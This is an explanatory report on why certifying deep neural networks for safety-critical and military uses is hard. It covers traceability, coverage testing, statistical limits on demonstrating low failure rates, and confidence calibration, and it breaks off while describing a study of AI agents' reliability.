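# Reliability and predictability requirements for deep learning in military and safety-critical uses

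## What certification asks for, and why trained networks are a problem

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behavior comes from numbers fitted to examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. Armed forces, companies and courts use such programs, or have considered using them, to choose targets, drive cars, move machinery, grant credit and advise judges. An error in any of these uses can badly harm someone who had no way to avoid it, so regulators, commanders and buyers want evidence that a system is reliable and predictable before it is used. Reliability is the probability that a system does what its task requires for a stated time or number of uses under stated conditions. Predictability is the degree to which people, or the system itself, can tell beforehand when and how the system will succeed or fail. Certification is an authority's formal judgment, based on evidence, that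 a system is acceptable for a stated use.

Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee study from the main US scientific advisory body, lists anti-lock brakes, flight controls, radiation therapy machines, reactor controls and missile guidance among its examples. The study covers only physical harm, so it excludes a wrongly refused loan or a wrongly lengthened prison sentence, even though the people affected are no more able to avoid these errors than a pedestrian is to avoid a vehicle's.

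No safety-critical system is perfectly safe. Engineers define risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates for that use, so the same aircraft faces different standards in airline and military service.

### From hazard to test: a braking controller

An anti-lock braking controller is a small computer that keeps a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard. Its engineers begin by identifying hazards, the conditions that can lead to harm. The wheels may lock, so that the driver can no longer steer, or the controller may release the brakes when it should not, so that the car fails to stop. The engineers estimate how likely and how severe each hazard is, choose a safeguard, and write it as a requirement precise enough to test.

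The requirement for locking wheels uses a quantity called slip. If the car moves at speed v and the rim of the wheel turns at speed u, then slip is s = (v − u) / v, which is 0 for a freely rolling wheel and 1 for a locked one. The requirement might be that if s exceeds 0.2 on any wheel while the driver brakes, the controller must release the pressure on that wheel within 10 milliseconds. At v = 20 meters per second and u = 15, slip is 0.25, so the controller must act. The design then calls for a speed sensor on each wheel, a routine that computes s, and a valve. The code contains a single comparison, "is s greater than 0.2?", which an inspector can follow back to the requirement and from there to the hazard, a property engineers call traceability.

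They also go through the parts one by one and ask how each could go wrong. A failure mode is a distinct way a system can go wrong, together with its cause, the conditions that bring it on and its effect. Suppose a broken wire leaves one sensor stuck at zero. Then u = 0 and s = 1, and the controller releases that wheel every time the driver brakes. So, before any wire breaks on the road, they add a requirement that the controller treat a sensor as broken and go back to plain brakes if its wheel still reads zero half a second after release while the other three turn.

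The engineers then test the system in two ways. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, for instance by feeding in slips of 0.19 and 0.21 and watching the valve. Validation checks that the specification and the system serve the real need. A controller can follow the 0.2 rule exactly and still take too long to stop the vehicle on loose gravel, where 0.2 may be the wrong figure. After testing, the engineers document the work for the certifier and monitor the system in service.

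Standards turn this sequence into requirements. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, and carmakers, railways and other industries have adapted it. Assessments of this kind grade systems by safety integrity level, from 1 (such as a traffic light) to 4 (such as a flight control system in which computers move the control surfaces). Higher levels require more redundancy and stricter testing. The standard for aviation software is DO-178C. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) lists some of its objectives, under which high-level software requirements must be accurate, consistent, verifiable and traceable to the requirements for the whole system.

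*AFE 87 Final Report* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) comes from a project that brought together Airbus, Boeing, NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration and other aerospace organizations. Redman and colleagues explain that certification evidence supports two claims: that the software does what its requirements specify, and that it does nothing else. To support the second claim, engineers measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. Code that no test of a requirement reaches is suspect, because it may contain a function that nobody asked for. Redman and colleagues also note that aviation safety assessments put no number on the reliability of software. The assessments assume that a strict enough process, applied to code that people can read and trace, makes design errors too unlikely to matter.

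### What training produces

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers a₁, a₂, … aₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and passes on

f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b).

The function f is usually simple. A common choice returns zero for any negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture, and the last layer gives the output, such as a score for "pedestrian". A network with two or more layers between them is called deep.

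At the start the weights are arbitrary and the output is useless. In the commonest form of training, developers supply many pictures with the right answer attached to each, and define a loss L, a number that grows with the network's errors. For every weight w, the training program works out how L would change if w changed slightly, and then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

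new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w),

where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this over the whole collection many times, for millions or billions of weights. Along the way the layers come to respond to useful patterns. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, describe a network that tells faces from cars: its early layers pick up edges and colors, its later ones noses and wheels. Nobody programmed a nose detector.

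Developers then freeze the weights and count errors on pictures held back from training. The loss rarely reaches zero even on the training pictures, and the National Academies note that zero loss there would not guarantee zero loss on pictures the network processes after deployment.

### Where the chain breaks

If the car has an emergency brake that relies on a camera and a trained network, the hazard is still easy to state, and so is the top-level requirement: brake when a pedestrian is in the path of the car. It is much harder to specify what the network must recognize. "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian or a car?" ask Redman and colleagues, who offer no answer. Defining a pedestrian as an upright figure on two legs excludes wheelchair users, and any longer definition will exclude someone else. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking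 a bicycle across the road at night. The National Academies recount that its perception system switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and that the braking came late.

Developers have training images instead of a written specification. The National Academies call such a specification always incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of camera images and other sensor readings. Safety then depends on the assumption that the network responds smoothly, so that an input between two training examples gets a response between theirs, but nothing in the network's weights assures this.

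Trained networks also fail the traceability requirement. A network's code is a short program for multiplying and adding, and with other weights the same code could sort mail or grade fruit. No line of it corresponds to "pedestrian". An engineer can print out all the weights, but Redman and colleagues observe that they do not describe the intended behavior, so nobody can trace them back to a requirement. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) similarly concludes that a human auditor of military software cannot judge from a model's code whether it is safe or reliable. Developers therefore cannot use the code to show that the software does nothing beyond its requirements. The machine learning study describes a network for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. In DO-178C's terms this is an unintended function, and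 inspecting the code would not have exposed it.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a European aviation regulator's report that describes the link from requirements to implementation as statistical. The paper adds that repeating a test proves little when a system's output varies by design. This objection applies to systems that draw their output partly at random. A vision network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same picture every time, but a change to the picture too small for a person to notice can change the output, so a correct result on one picture doesn't guarantee a correct result on a similar one.

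Code coverage, the usual measure of how complete a software test is, works poorly for neural networks. Pei and colleagues found that for most of the networks they tested, a single randomly picked input ran 100 percent of the code, which would count as a complete test by this measure. The same input activated fewer than 10 percent of the neurons, so they proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons that at least one test input drives above a set threshold.

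Later work casts doubt on neuron coverage as a substitute for code coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought neuron coverage close to 100 percent, and reports that errors in unusual cases continued to appear after that point. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) explains why the analogy with ordinary software fails. Software testers trust coverage because they assume that inputs which run the same code behave alike, so one test can stand for many. Adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered slightly to cause an error, violate that assumption. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) reports that preliminary experiments show no significant correlation between coverage measures for networks and either their performance or their resistance to adversarial inputs.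 A test set with high coverage may merely share the biases of the training set.

Testing is still useful. Pei and colleagues built a tool that found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One network correctly steered left on a road image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. However, the number of errors that testing finds does not show how many remain.

Traditional certification can also check every path a program can take, or prove that all of them are correct. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, argues that deep networks have too many paths for either. Redman and colleagues mention an aircraft collision avoidance network with only 300 neurons between input and output. Each neuron either passes on the sum it computes or gives zero, so in theory there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰, though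 many can never occur. Networks that process images are far larger.

### Two engineering cultures

The National Academies' machine learning study, released in October 2025, describes the field as of the end of 2024. The committee considers its most important finding to be that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and rarely meet. Researchers compete on the average accuracy of a single component and like models that work everywhere, which leaves the conditions of use undefined. Safety engineers begin with a whole system in a stated environment and ask what could hurt someone.

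The best image classifier the National Academies cite, from a 2019 paper, correctly labels 97 percent of a standard set of pictures. They compare this with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose because their study does not specify whether the baseline counts errors per hour, per use or per picture. But the gap is too large for any choice of unit to close, and the committee judges that existing machine learning methods cannot close it alone.

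Training itself causes part of the problem. Minimizing average loss can mean allowing more errors on rare cases to reduce errors on common ones, and accidents tend to happen in rare cases. The committee therefore wants engineers to divide the conditions of use into scenarios, such as a right turn across a crosswalk, and set data requirements and an accuracy target for each. A separate team would collect the data for verification. The National Academies concede that some of the assumptions behind the result still cannot be checked before deployment, especially the assumption that the data vary in every way that will matter on the road.

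The study recommends that engineers design safety-critical systems to be safer than their parts, rather than exclude networks from them. For example, radar or lidar (a laser rangefinder) can back up a camera. According to the study, engineers must understand the failure modes of the learned component to design such systems.

### The argument in four premises

A stricter line of reasoning arrives at the same demand. It has four premises.

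1. *Where a system can do grave harm to people who did not choose the risk, whoever fields it must show the limit of that harm before use.* This is a moral and legal claim. It puts the burden of proof on the developer or operator and rules out learning the limit from the casualties.

2. *They can show the limit in only two ways: by enough observation under like conditions, or by a model of the system from which they can work out where it fails.* A tire maker can run a thousand tires to destruction on roads like those its customers use. The engineers of the braking controller took the other way when they deduced from the design what a stuck sensor would do.

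3. *For rare failures, and for conditions that change or that an opponent shapes, nobody can get enough observation.* The rarer the failure, the longer the trial has to run, and a trial under last year's conditions, or without an enemy, may not resemble the use.

4. *No adequate model of deep networks exists yet.* "Model" here means an account that does for a network what the wiring diagram and the code do for the brake. One candidate is mathematical proof about a network's behavior, and the National Academies put current proof methods orders of magnitude behind the perception networks in use. This premise describes the state of a science, so it could cease to be true.

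If all four hold, nobody can currently establish a limit on the harm a deep network could cause when its failures are severe and rare, or when its environment changes or includes adversaries. Observation cannot establish that limit, and there is no model from which to derive it. Certification in such uses therefore requires knowledge of the network's failure modes, meaning what makes it fail, under which conditions, and with what effect.

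An average error rate doesn't show which cases a network fails on. Two emergency braking systems might each miss 3 percent of the pedestrians in their test images. If the first system's misses are random, it will very likely detect a pedestrian it missed in one camera frame when it processes the next, a fraction of a second later. If the second system's misses are all people pushing bicycles at night, the car will not brake for those people at all.

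## Reliability: how rarely a system may fail, and how much testing can show it

The 3 percent miss rate of the two emergency brakes only describes their performance on a set of test images. A statement of reliability must also specify the function, the conditions and the exposure (in hours, miles or uses). A complete claim would be that the system has a 0.999 probability of braking for every pedestrian in its path over 10,000 hours of driving on dry city streets in daylight.

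Accuracy leaves out the exposure. If a network makes K decisions an hour and each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt).

A neural network in a car that is right 99.9 percent of the time and processes ten images a second makes 36 errors an hour on average. Whether any of these errors matters depends on how the rest of the car uses the network's output.

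Reliability also differs from safety. The braking controller that always follows its 0.2 slip rule is reliable, but it may still be unsafe on gravel. A delivery robot that stops whenever its camera fogs over is unreliable but hurts nobody. Reliability also depends on what counts as a failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a survey of how established reliability methods carry over to AI, counts it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person.

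### The target rates

US and European regulators require that any failure condition that would destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which their guidance defines as about once in a billion flight hours or less often. IEC 61508 sets its safety integrity levels on two scales, one for systems that operate continuously or often and one for systems that are needed once a year or less.

| Safety integrity level | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Rare use: failures per use |
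|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

These figures apply to a whole safety function, so engineers can meet them with parts that are individually less reliable. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) gives an example from the car industry, where two components built to the second-lowest of four safety levels can together satisfy the highest if they are properly independent.

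The figures are also hard to apply to software. Lohn quotes DO-178C, under which the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". Aviation engineers rely on a strict process and readable code instead. A trained network lacks readable code, so testing is the obvious way to estimate how often it will fail.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a system fails with unknown probability p in each of n independent trials, and gets through all of them. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

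(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. A thousand clean trials therefore support a limit of 3 in 1,000, and an engineer who wants to show a limit of p needs about 3/p clean trials. The 95 percent figure means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean run of this length would have had less than one chance in 20. It does not mean that the rate is below the limit with 95 percent probability.

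For a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, the rule gives three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. A thousand units running day and night would need 340 years.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the 2013 US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

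The 275-million-mile test is the shortest case because it assumes no deaths. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so it would pass only one time in 20. Even a fleet ten times safer would fail about one time in four. Once deaths occur, the developer has to estimate the fatality rate, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating it to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. If the cars really are 20 percent safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it, which would take the same hundred cars 518 years.

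Testing for more common harms takes far less driving. With no failures, 3.9 million miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million miles would be enough for reported crashes. The hundred cars would take two months to drive the first distance and one month to drive the second.

### The case against testing alone

Engineers had worked through this arithmetic for ordinary software long before deep networks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered systems that are allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ on a flight of one to ten hours. They examined two ways to avoid the long test and rejected both.

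Reliability growth models use a program's repair history to predict how often it will fail. In Butler and Finelli's data, one program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But by then the remaining bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

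The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version is wrong on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more are wrong together with probability

3p² = 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹².

At one input a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, from parts that anyone can test. This figure holds only if the parts fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment can establish independence where it would be most useful. If joint failures came once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show none. Engineers call failures from a shared cause common-mode failures, and Pan and colleagues report the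 same problem among AI agents built on a single model.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, took a different route to a similar conclusion. They asked what a record of success allows someone to predict. If an assessor starts with no reason to favor one failure rate over another, and the system then runs for T hours without failing, the probability that it runs another t hours is

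T / (T + t).

When t equals T, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for a thousand more without failure. That is very far from a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, can raise the assessor's confidence, but they judged that all the evidence combined still could not show that a system meets the highest targets.

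None of this depends on how the software works inside, so it applies unchanged to trained networks. Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defense laboratory, offers a partial reply in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, an engineer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

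### How far networks are from the targets

Lohn's 2020 comparison is now mainly of historical interest, but its method is still useful. The best image classifiers of the time had accuracy percentages in the upper 80s, or in the upper 90s if any of five guesses could count. Both figures mean more than one error in a hundred uses, which puts the classifiers in the lowest band of the per-use scale at best. The hourly scale is much harsher because a classifier that processes ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. Even the loosest aviation target that Lohn lists, one failure in a thousand hours, would require an accuracy of 0.99999997.

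Lohn also questioned the common description of AI as brittle, working well within certain bounds and breaking outside them. The networks failed too often even within their bounds, and their performance declined gradually outside them, sometimes at a rate comparable to people's.

Newer components still fall short of the required reliability. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses the example of a trained detector that missed 106 of 2,440 cones, or about one in 23.

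Such figures are not accident rates, because Lohn's conversion treats every wrong label as a dangerous failure, while a real car may get the label right in the next frame or detect the object on radar. By Lohn's account, classifiers already did better than people on that benchmark, and industries have spent a century building systems that tolerate human mistakes. The figures still support the National Academies' view that machine learning can't close the gap alone. Whether backups can close it depends on whether they fail independently, an assumption that Butler and Finelli found nobody could test.

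### When exposure is plentiful

The argument's third premise, that nobody can observe a system enough, applies only to rare failures and to conditions that change or that an opponent shapes, so it leaves out many uses. A level 1 protection system that engineers can test repeatedly needs 30 to 300 trials without a failure, and a level 2 system needs up to 3,000. Work vehicles on a farm or in a factory yard may also have modest reliability targets. Showing that a vehicle fails less than once per thousand miles takes about 3,000 miles without a failure.

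Large fleets make it possible to measure even rarer failures. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year. If driverless cars drove one percent of that, they would cover 275 million miles in under four days and 11 billion in less than five months. Observation is therefore feasible for road deaths, and today's robotaxi fleets are well on the way to the mileage needed. But a fleet that large would already be in use, and the first premise requires evidence before use. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) sets out the case for releasing cars early anyway. They might improve sooner and save more lives overall, though crashes while the technology is immature could also turn the public against it. A middle course is to release a few vehicles and add a few more as those prove safe, which keeps the early risk small.

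Fleet evidence also rests on the assumption that trials are independent and the failure rate is steady. Pan and colleagues tested this assumption using records of 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when cars from four companies left autonomous mode on California roads. For two of the companies, the monthly counts varied two to three times as much as a simple model of independent events allows. After correcting for this extra variation, they could not distinguish Waymo's apparent improvement from chance. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, after observing failures, an assessor needs more further testing if they came in a row than if they were scattered.

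Averages over a fleet can also hide a dangerous situation. *CUBICS* (2026) therefore models the probability of failure separately for each kind of situation. This is more informative, but it divides the exposure among the situations, and the rarest ones get the least.

More trials do not help in the same way against an opponent, because the 3/n rule is based on trials drawn at random from the conditions of use. If a network fails on one input in a million, a million random trials may well miss that input, but an enemy who finds it can present it every time.

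### Adding what the assessor already knows

Littlewood and Strigini assume an assessor who starts from ignorance, but real assessors usually know something about a system before its first road test. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge without exaggerating it. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the assessor states a complete distribution of belief over all possible failure rates, which few people can honestly do, and updates it with the test results. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) require only two numbers: the failure rate ε that the developers aimed for, and the assessor's confidence θ that they achieved it. Many distributions fit those two numbers, and the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence after testing.

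With no failures, the worst case puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε, and the rest on a rate just above p, the limit the assessor wants to show. After n clean miles, the odds that the system meets the limit are approximately

θ / (1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε)).

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate and ε to a hundredth of it. Confidence of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1. If the prior probability θ is 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1 and testing only has to multiply them by 2.1, which takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. Testing takes 476 million miles if θ is 0.1, because the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to be multiplied by 171.

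So the saving comes almost entirely from the prior confidence. An assessor who began with θ at 0.95 would need no miles. To justify a high value, Zhao and colleagues suggest a backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop. It would have no learned components and be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. That is a sound idea, but the assurance then comes from a model of the backup, and the network remains as opaque as before. Once people have died, the method can also require far more miles than the classical calculation. After 43 deaths, showing that the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers takes 79 billion miles instead of 5 billion.

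The level of detail in error logs also affects how much testing seems sufficient. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a car's planned maneuver or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Suppose it makes one error after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the log records the type of error, a cautious assessor needs some ten trillion further error-free decisions to regain 95 percent confidence. If the log records only that an error occurred, the same method appears to need about a thousand times fewer, so the less detailed log makes even a cautious assessment more optimistic.

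Under weaker starting assumptions, no number of further successes restores the confidence. It may be that no acceptable monitor ever makes a certain type of error. If the assessor cannot rule that out, a single error of that type may prove that this monitor is unacceptable. To get a trustworthy number from operating data, an assessor must already know something about how the system can fail.

### Simulation and accelerated testing

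Simulation avoids waiting for rare events by producing them on purpose. Imagine that a person pushing a bicycle across an unlit road turns up once in ten million miles, and that in a simulator the car hits 4 of 1,000 such people. The scenario then contributes

4/1,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰

collisions per mile, a rate that would take billions of miles to bound on the road. The general technique is called importance sampling: testers draw dangerous cases more often than they occur and scale the results back down.

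The calculation is correct only if the network responds to the simulated scene as it would to the real one, analysts know how often each scenario occurs, and the list of scenarios is complete. An omitted scenario adds nothing to the total, even if it would kill many people. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind typically depend on a validated simulator or on other detailed data and assumptions.

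Pan and colleagues distinguish three ways to speed up testing: using the system more frequently, giving it harder inputs, and making its surroundings harsher, for example with bad weather or failing tools. More frequent use can shorten the time needed to estimate a failure rate. Harder inputs and harsher surroundings reveal failures sooner, but testers can't tell from them how often those failures will occur in service unless they also know how common such conditions are.

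In 1993, running tests faster than normal use promised little. Butler and Finelli calculated that a flight computer with ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing at normal speed, while a system with one input a day might need 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second. Greater computing power has since made much more simulated testing possible. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had simulated more than ten billion miles and driven 20 million on roads. Testing is now limited by the supply of realistic inputs with known right answers.

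The second premise allows only observation or a model of the system. Simulation combines the two, because testers observe the real network inside a model of its surroundings, so the premise must also allow such combinations. But the model of the surroundings then needs its own evidence, even for the rarest events that matter, where real data are scarcest.

### After an update

The evidence discussed so far applies to only one version of the system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software. Pan and colleagues extend this condition to changes in a system's data sources and tools.

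With ordinary software, an engineer can often trace which functions a change affects and retest those. Retraining a network can change millions of weights, and no one can tell from the new weights which responses have stayed the same. The new version may do better on average and still fail on a case that the old one handled.

Zhao and colleagues quantify the loss. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million clean miles from their earlier example, and the developer replaces it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is at least as safe as A, the old miles count in full. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, B needs 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80 percent, B needs about 170 million, more than A needed from the start, because the assessor has only a weak comparison with A and no direct confidence in B's design. The same figures apply if an unchanged car moves to a new city.

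Frequent updates make reliability harder to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars drive about 1.8 million miles a month. If the developer retrains the network monthly and cannot reuse evidence from earlier versions, a month without deaths supports an upper limit of 3 deaths per 1.8 million miles, which is about 150 times the rate for human drivers.

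## Predictability: knowing when and how a system will fail

Predictability means knowing whether a system will work in a particular use. A failure rate doesn't provide this, because it describes many uses together. A driver setting out on a foggy morning may know that the emergency brake misses one time in a thousand and still not know whether it will work on this trip. A system can also be predictable without being reliable, as when a brake never works.

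Consistency and understandability are easy to confuse with predictability. Consistency is the degree to which a system does the same thing when given the same task under the same conditions. Understandability is how well people can grasp why a system behaves as it does. Participants in international discussions of military AI often ask for "transparency", which, according to *Through a Glass, Darkly*, covers understandability, predictability, reliability, explainability and interpretability.

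Anyone who has studied mechanics understands how speed, spin and gravity determine the result of a coin toss. But nobody can predict the result of a fair toss, because it depends on differences in the throw that are too small to control. Only the rate of heads is predictable. In 10,000 tosses, the number of heads will almost always fall between 4,800 and 5,200.

Suppose a network recognizes pedestrians in clear air but misses every one of them in fog, and nobody knows why. Its failures are predictable even though they are not understood, because anyone who can see fog can tell when they will happen. The network is also consistent, since it fails in fog every time, but its reliability depends on how often it operates in fog.

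### What operators can predict

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), applied these ideas to weapons. UNIDIR summarizes the common demand as being that AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand.

The study distinguishes technical predictability, which concerns how a system performs under given conditions, from operational predictability, which concerns what it will do on a mission. Holland Michel's example is a drone that maps a network of tunnels on its own. The drone may be exceptionally reliable, but its operators cannot predict which actions it will take because they do not know what it will find.

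Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, answers that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels, and even of a simple program with one fixed output for every input. Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the useful question is whether operators can predict what a system will do with a given input.

An engineer can find out what a network with fixed weights will do with an exact picture by running the network on it. Operators, however, have only a description beforehand, such as "fog" or "a crowded street at dusk", and need to know what the network will do with every picture that fits it. Wood concedes that no training can cover every scenario from every angle in every kind of weather, so these systems will almost always be able to behave unexpectedly.

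### When an expected failure is better than a rarer one

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adopts a principle from aviation and nuclear engineering that predictable failures are better than rarer, unpredictable ones. The paper doesn't argue for this principle, and its appendix says only that predictable failures are "often preferable". Simple arithmetic shows when the principle holds.

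System A fails only in fog, which makes up 5 percent of its cases. It recognizes fog and hands those cases to a person, or stops, at a cost c each time. System B fails in 1 percent of cases, in no pattern that anyone has found, and each failure does harm H. The average cost per case is 0.05c for A and 0.01H for B, so A is better only if

H > 5c.

A is far better if a handover causes a minute's delay and a failure can kill someone. B is better if both systems sort mail and a misrouted letter costs only twice as much as sorting one by hand.

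This result assumes that A detects fog every time. If it misses one foggy case in five, then 1 percent of all its cases are undetected failures, the same share as B. Because A also has handovers, it is then worse however large H is. If it misses one foggy case in ten, H must exceed 9c for A to be better. False alarms also raise the threshold, to 14.5c if A detects all fog but also hands over a tenth of the clear cases.

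A also needs a fallback. There may be nobody to take over a missile in its last second of flight, and the driver who needs to take over a fast-moving car may be looking at a phone. Without a fallback, every foggy case causes harm H, and A does five times as much harm as B. An opponent who learns about the weakness can exploit it with smoke. If smoke makes half of A's cases unusable, H has to exceed 50c for A to be the better choice.

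B may also be easier to repair than it seems if its misses are truly random, because a second look will usually correct them, whereas it doesn't help in fog. But misses that seem random often follow a pattern nobody has found. B will then make the same mistake on the second look, and engineers can't design a detector for it.

The principle therefore holds for severe harms if a dependable detector and a safe fallback exist. To build the detector, engineers must be able to identify the failure mode by something a sensor can measure.

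### Scoring a system's confidence

The detector can be a separate fog sensor, but developers often use the network's own confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that comes with each answer. Suppose they test two versions of a network on ten road scenes, eight clear and two foggy. Both versions get the clear scenes right and the foggy ones wrong, and differ only in their confidence.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
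|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the 8 clear scenes | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Confidence in the 2 foggy scenes | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 | 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04 |

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Testers group the cases by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Version 1 gives all ten scenes a confidence of 0.8, so they form one group, and it gets eight right, so the gap is zero.

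Discrimination is a system's ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Testers pair each right answer with each wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Ties count as half, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.

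Version 1 is perfectly calibrated, like a forecaster who announces a 50 percent chance of heads before every coin toss, but it can't support a handover because any threshold hands over either all ten scenes or none. Version 2 is worse calibrated, but a threshold of 0.5 hands over exactly the two foggy scenes.

The Brier score reflects both properties, and it rewards honesty. If the true chance of being right is p and the system states c, its expected score is

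p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero when the system states the true chance. The second does not depend on c and shrinks as p approaches 1, so a more accurate system gets a better score even if it is no better at recognizing its errors.

All these figures describe the test scenes. A network trained without fog may still give a confidence of 0.9 in foggy scenes. Conformal prediction, which turns confidence scores into statistical guarantees, also depends on assumptions about the data.

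### How well AI agents predict their own failures

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured these properties in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. They use "reliability" to cover four dimensions, with twelve metrics in all.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of resources |
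| Robustness | performance despite tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | share of tasks without a rule violation; severity of the violations |

They acknowledge that this departs from the classical definition of reliability. We cannot assign a failure probability to an open-ended agent because nobody has yet settled what counts as a failure, which tasks the agent will face, or under what conditions.

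The study measured outcome consistency by running each task five times. If the agent succeeds in a share q of the runs, the task scores (2q − 1)². An agent that approves a valid refund in three of the five runs scores 0.04, while one that always approves it or always refuses it scores 1. With few repetitions, the score is too high on average. Over five runs, an agent that succeeded or failed by coin toss would have an expected score of 0.2 instead of 0.

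The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It tested them as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. The study also tested the agents on five rewordings of each task and injected tool faults at a rate of 20 percent. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

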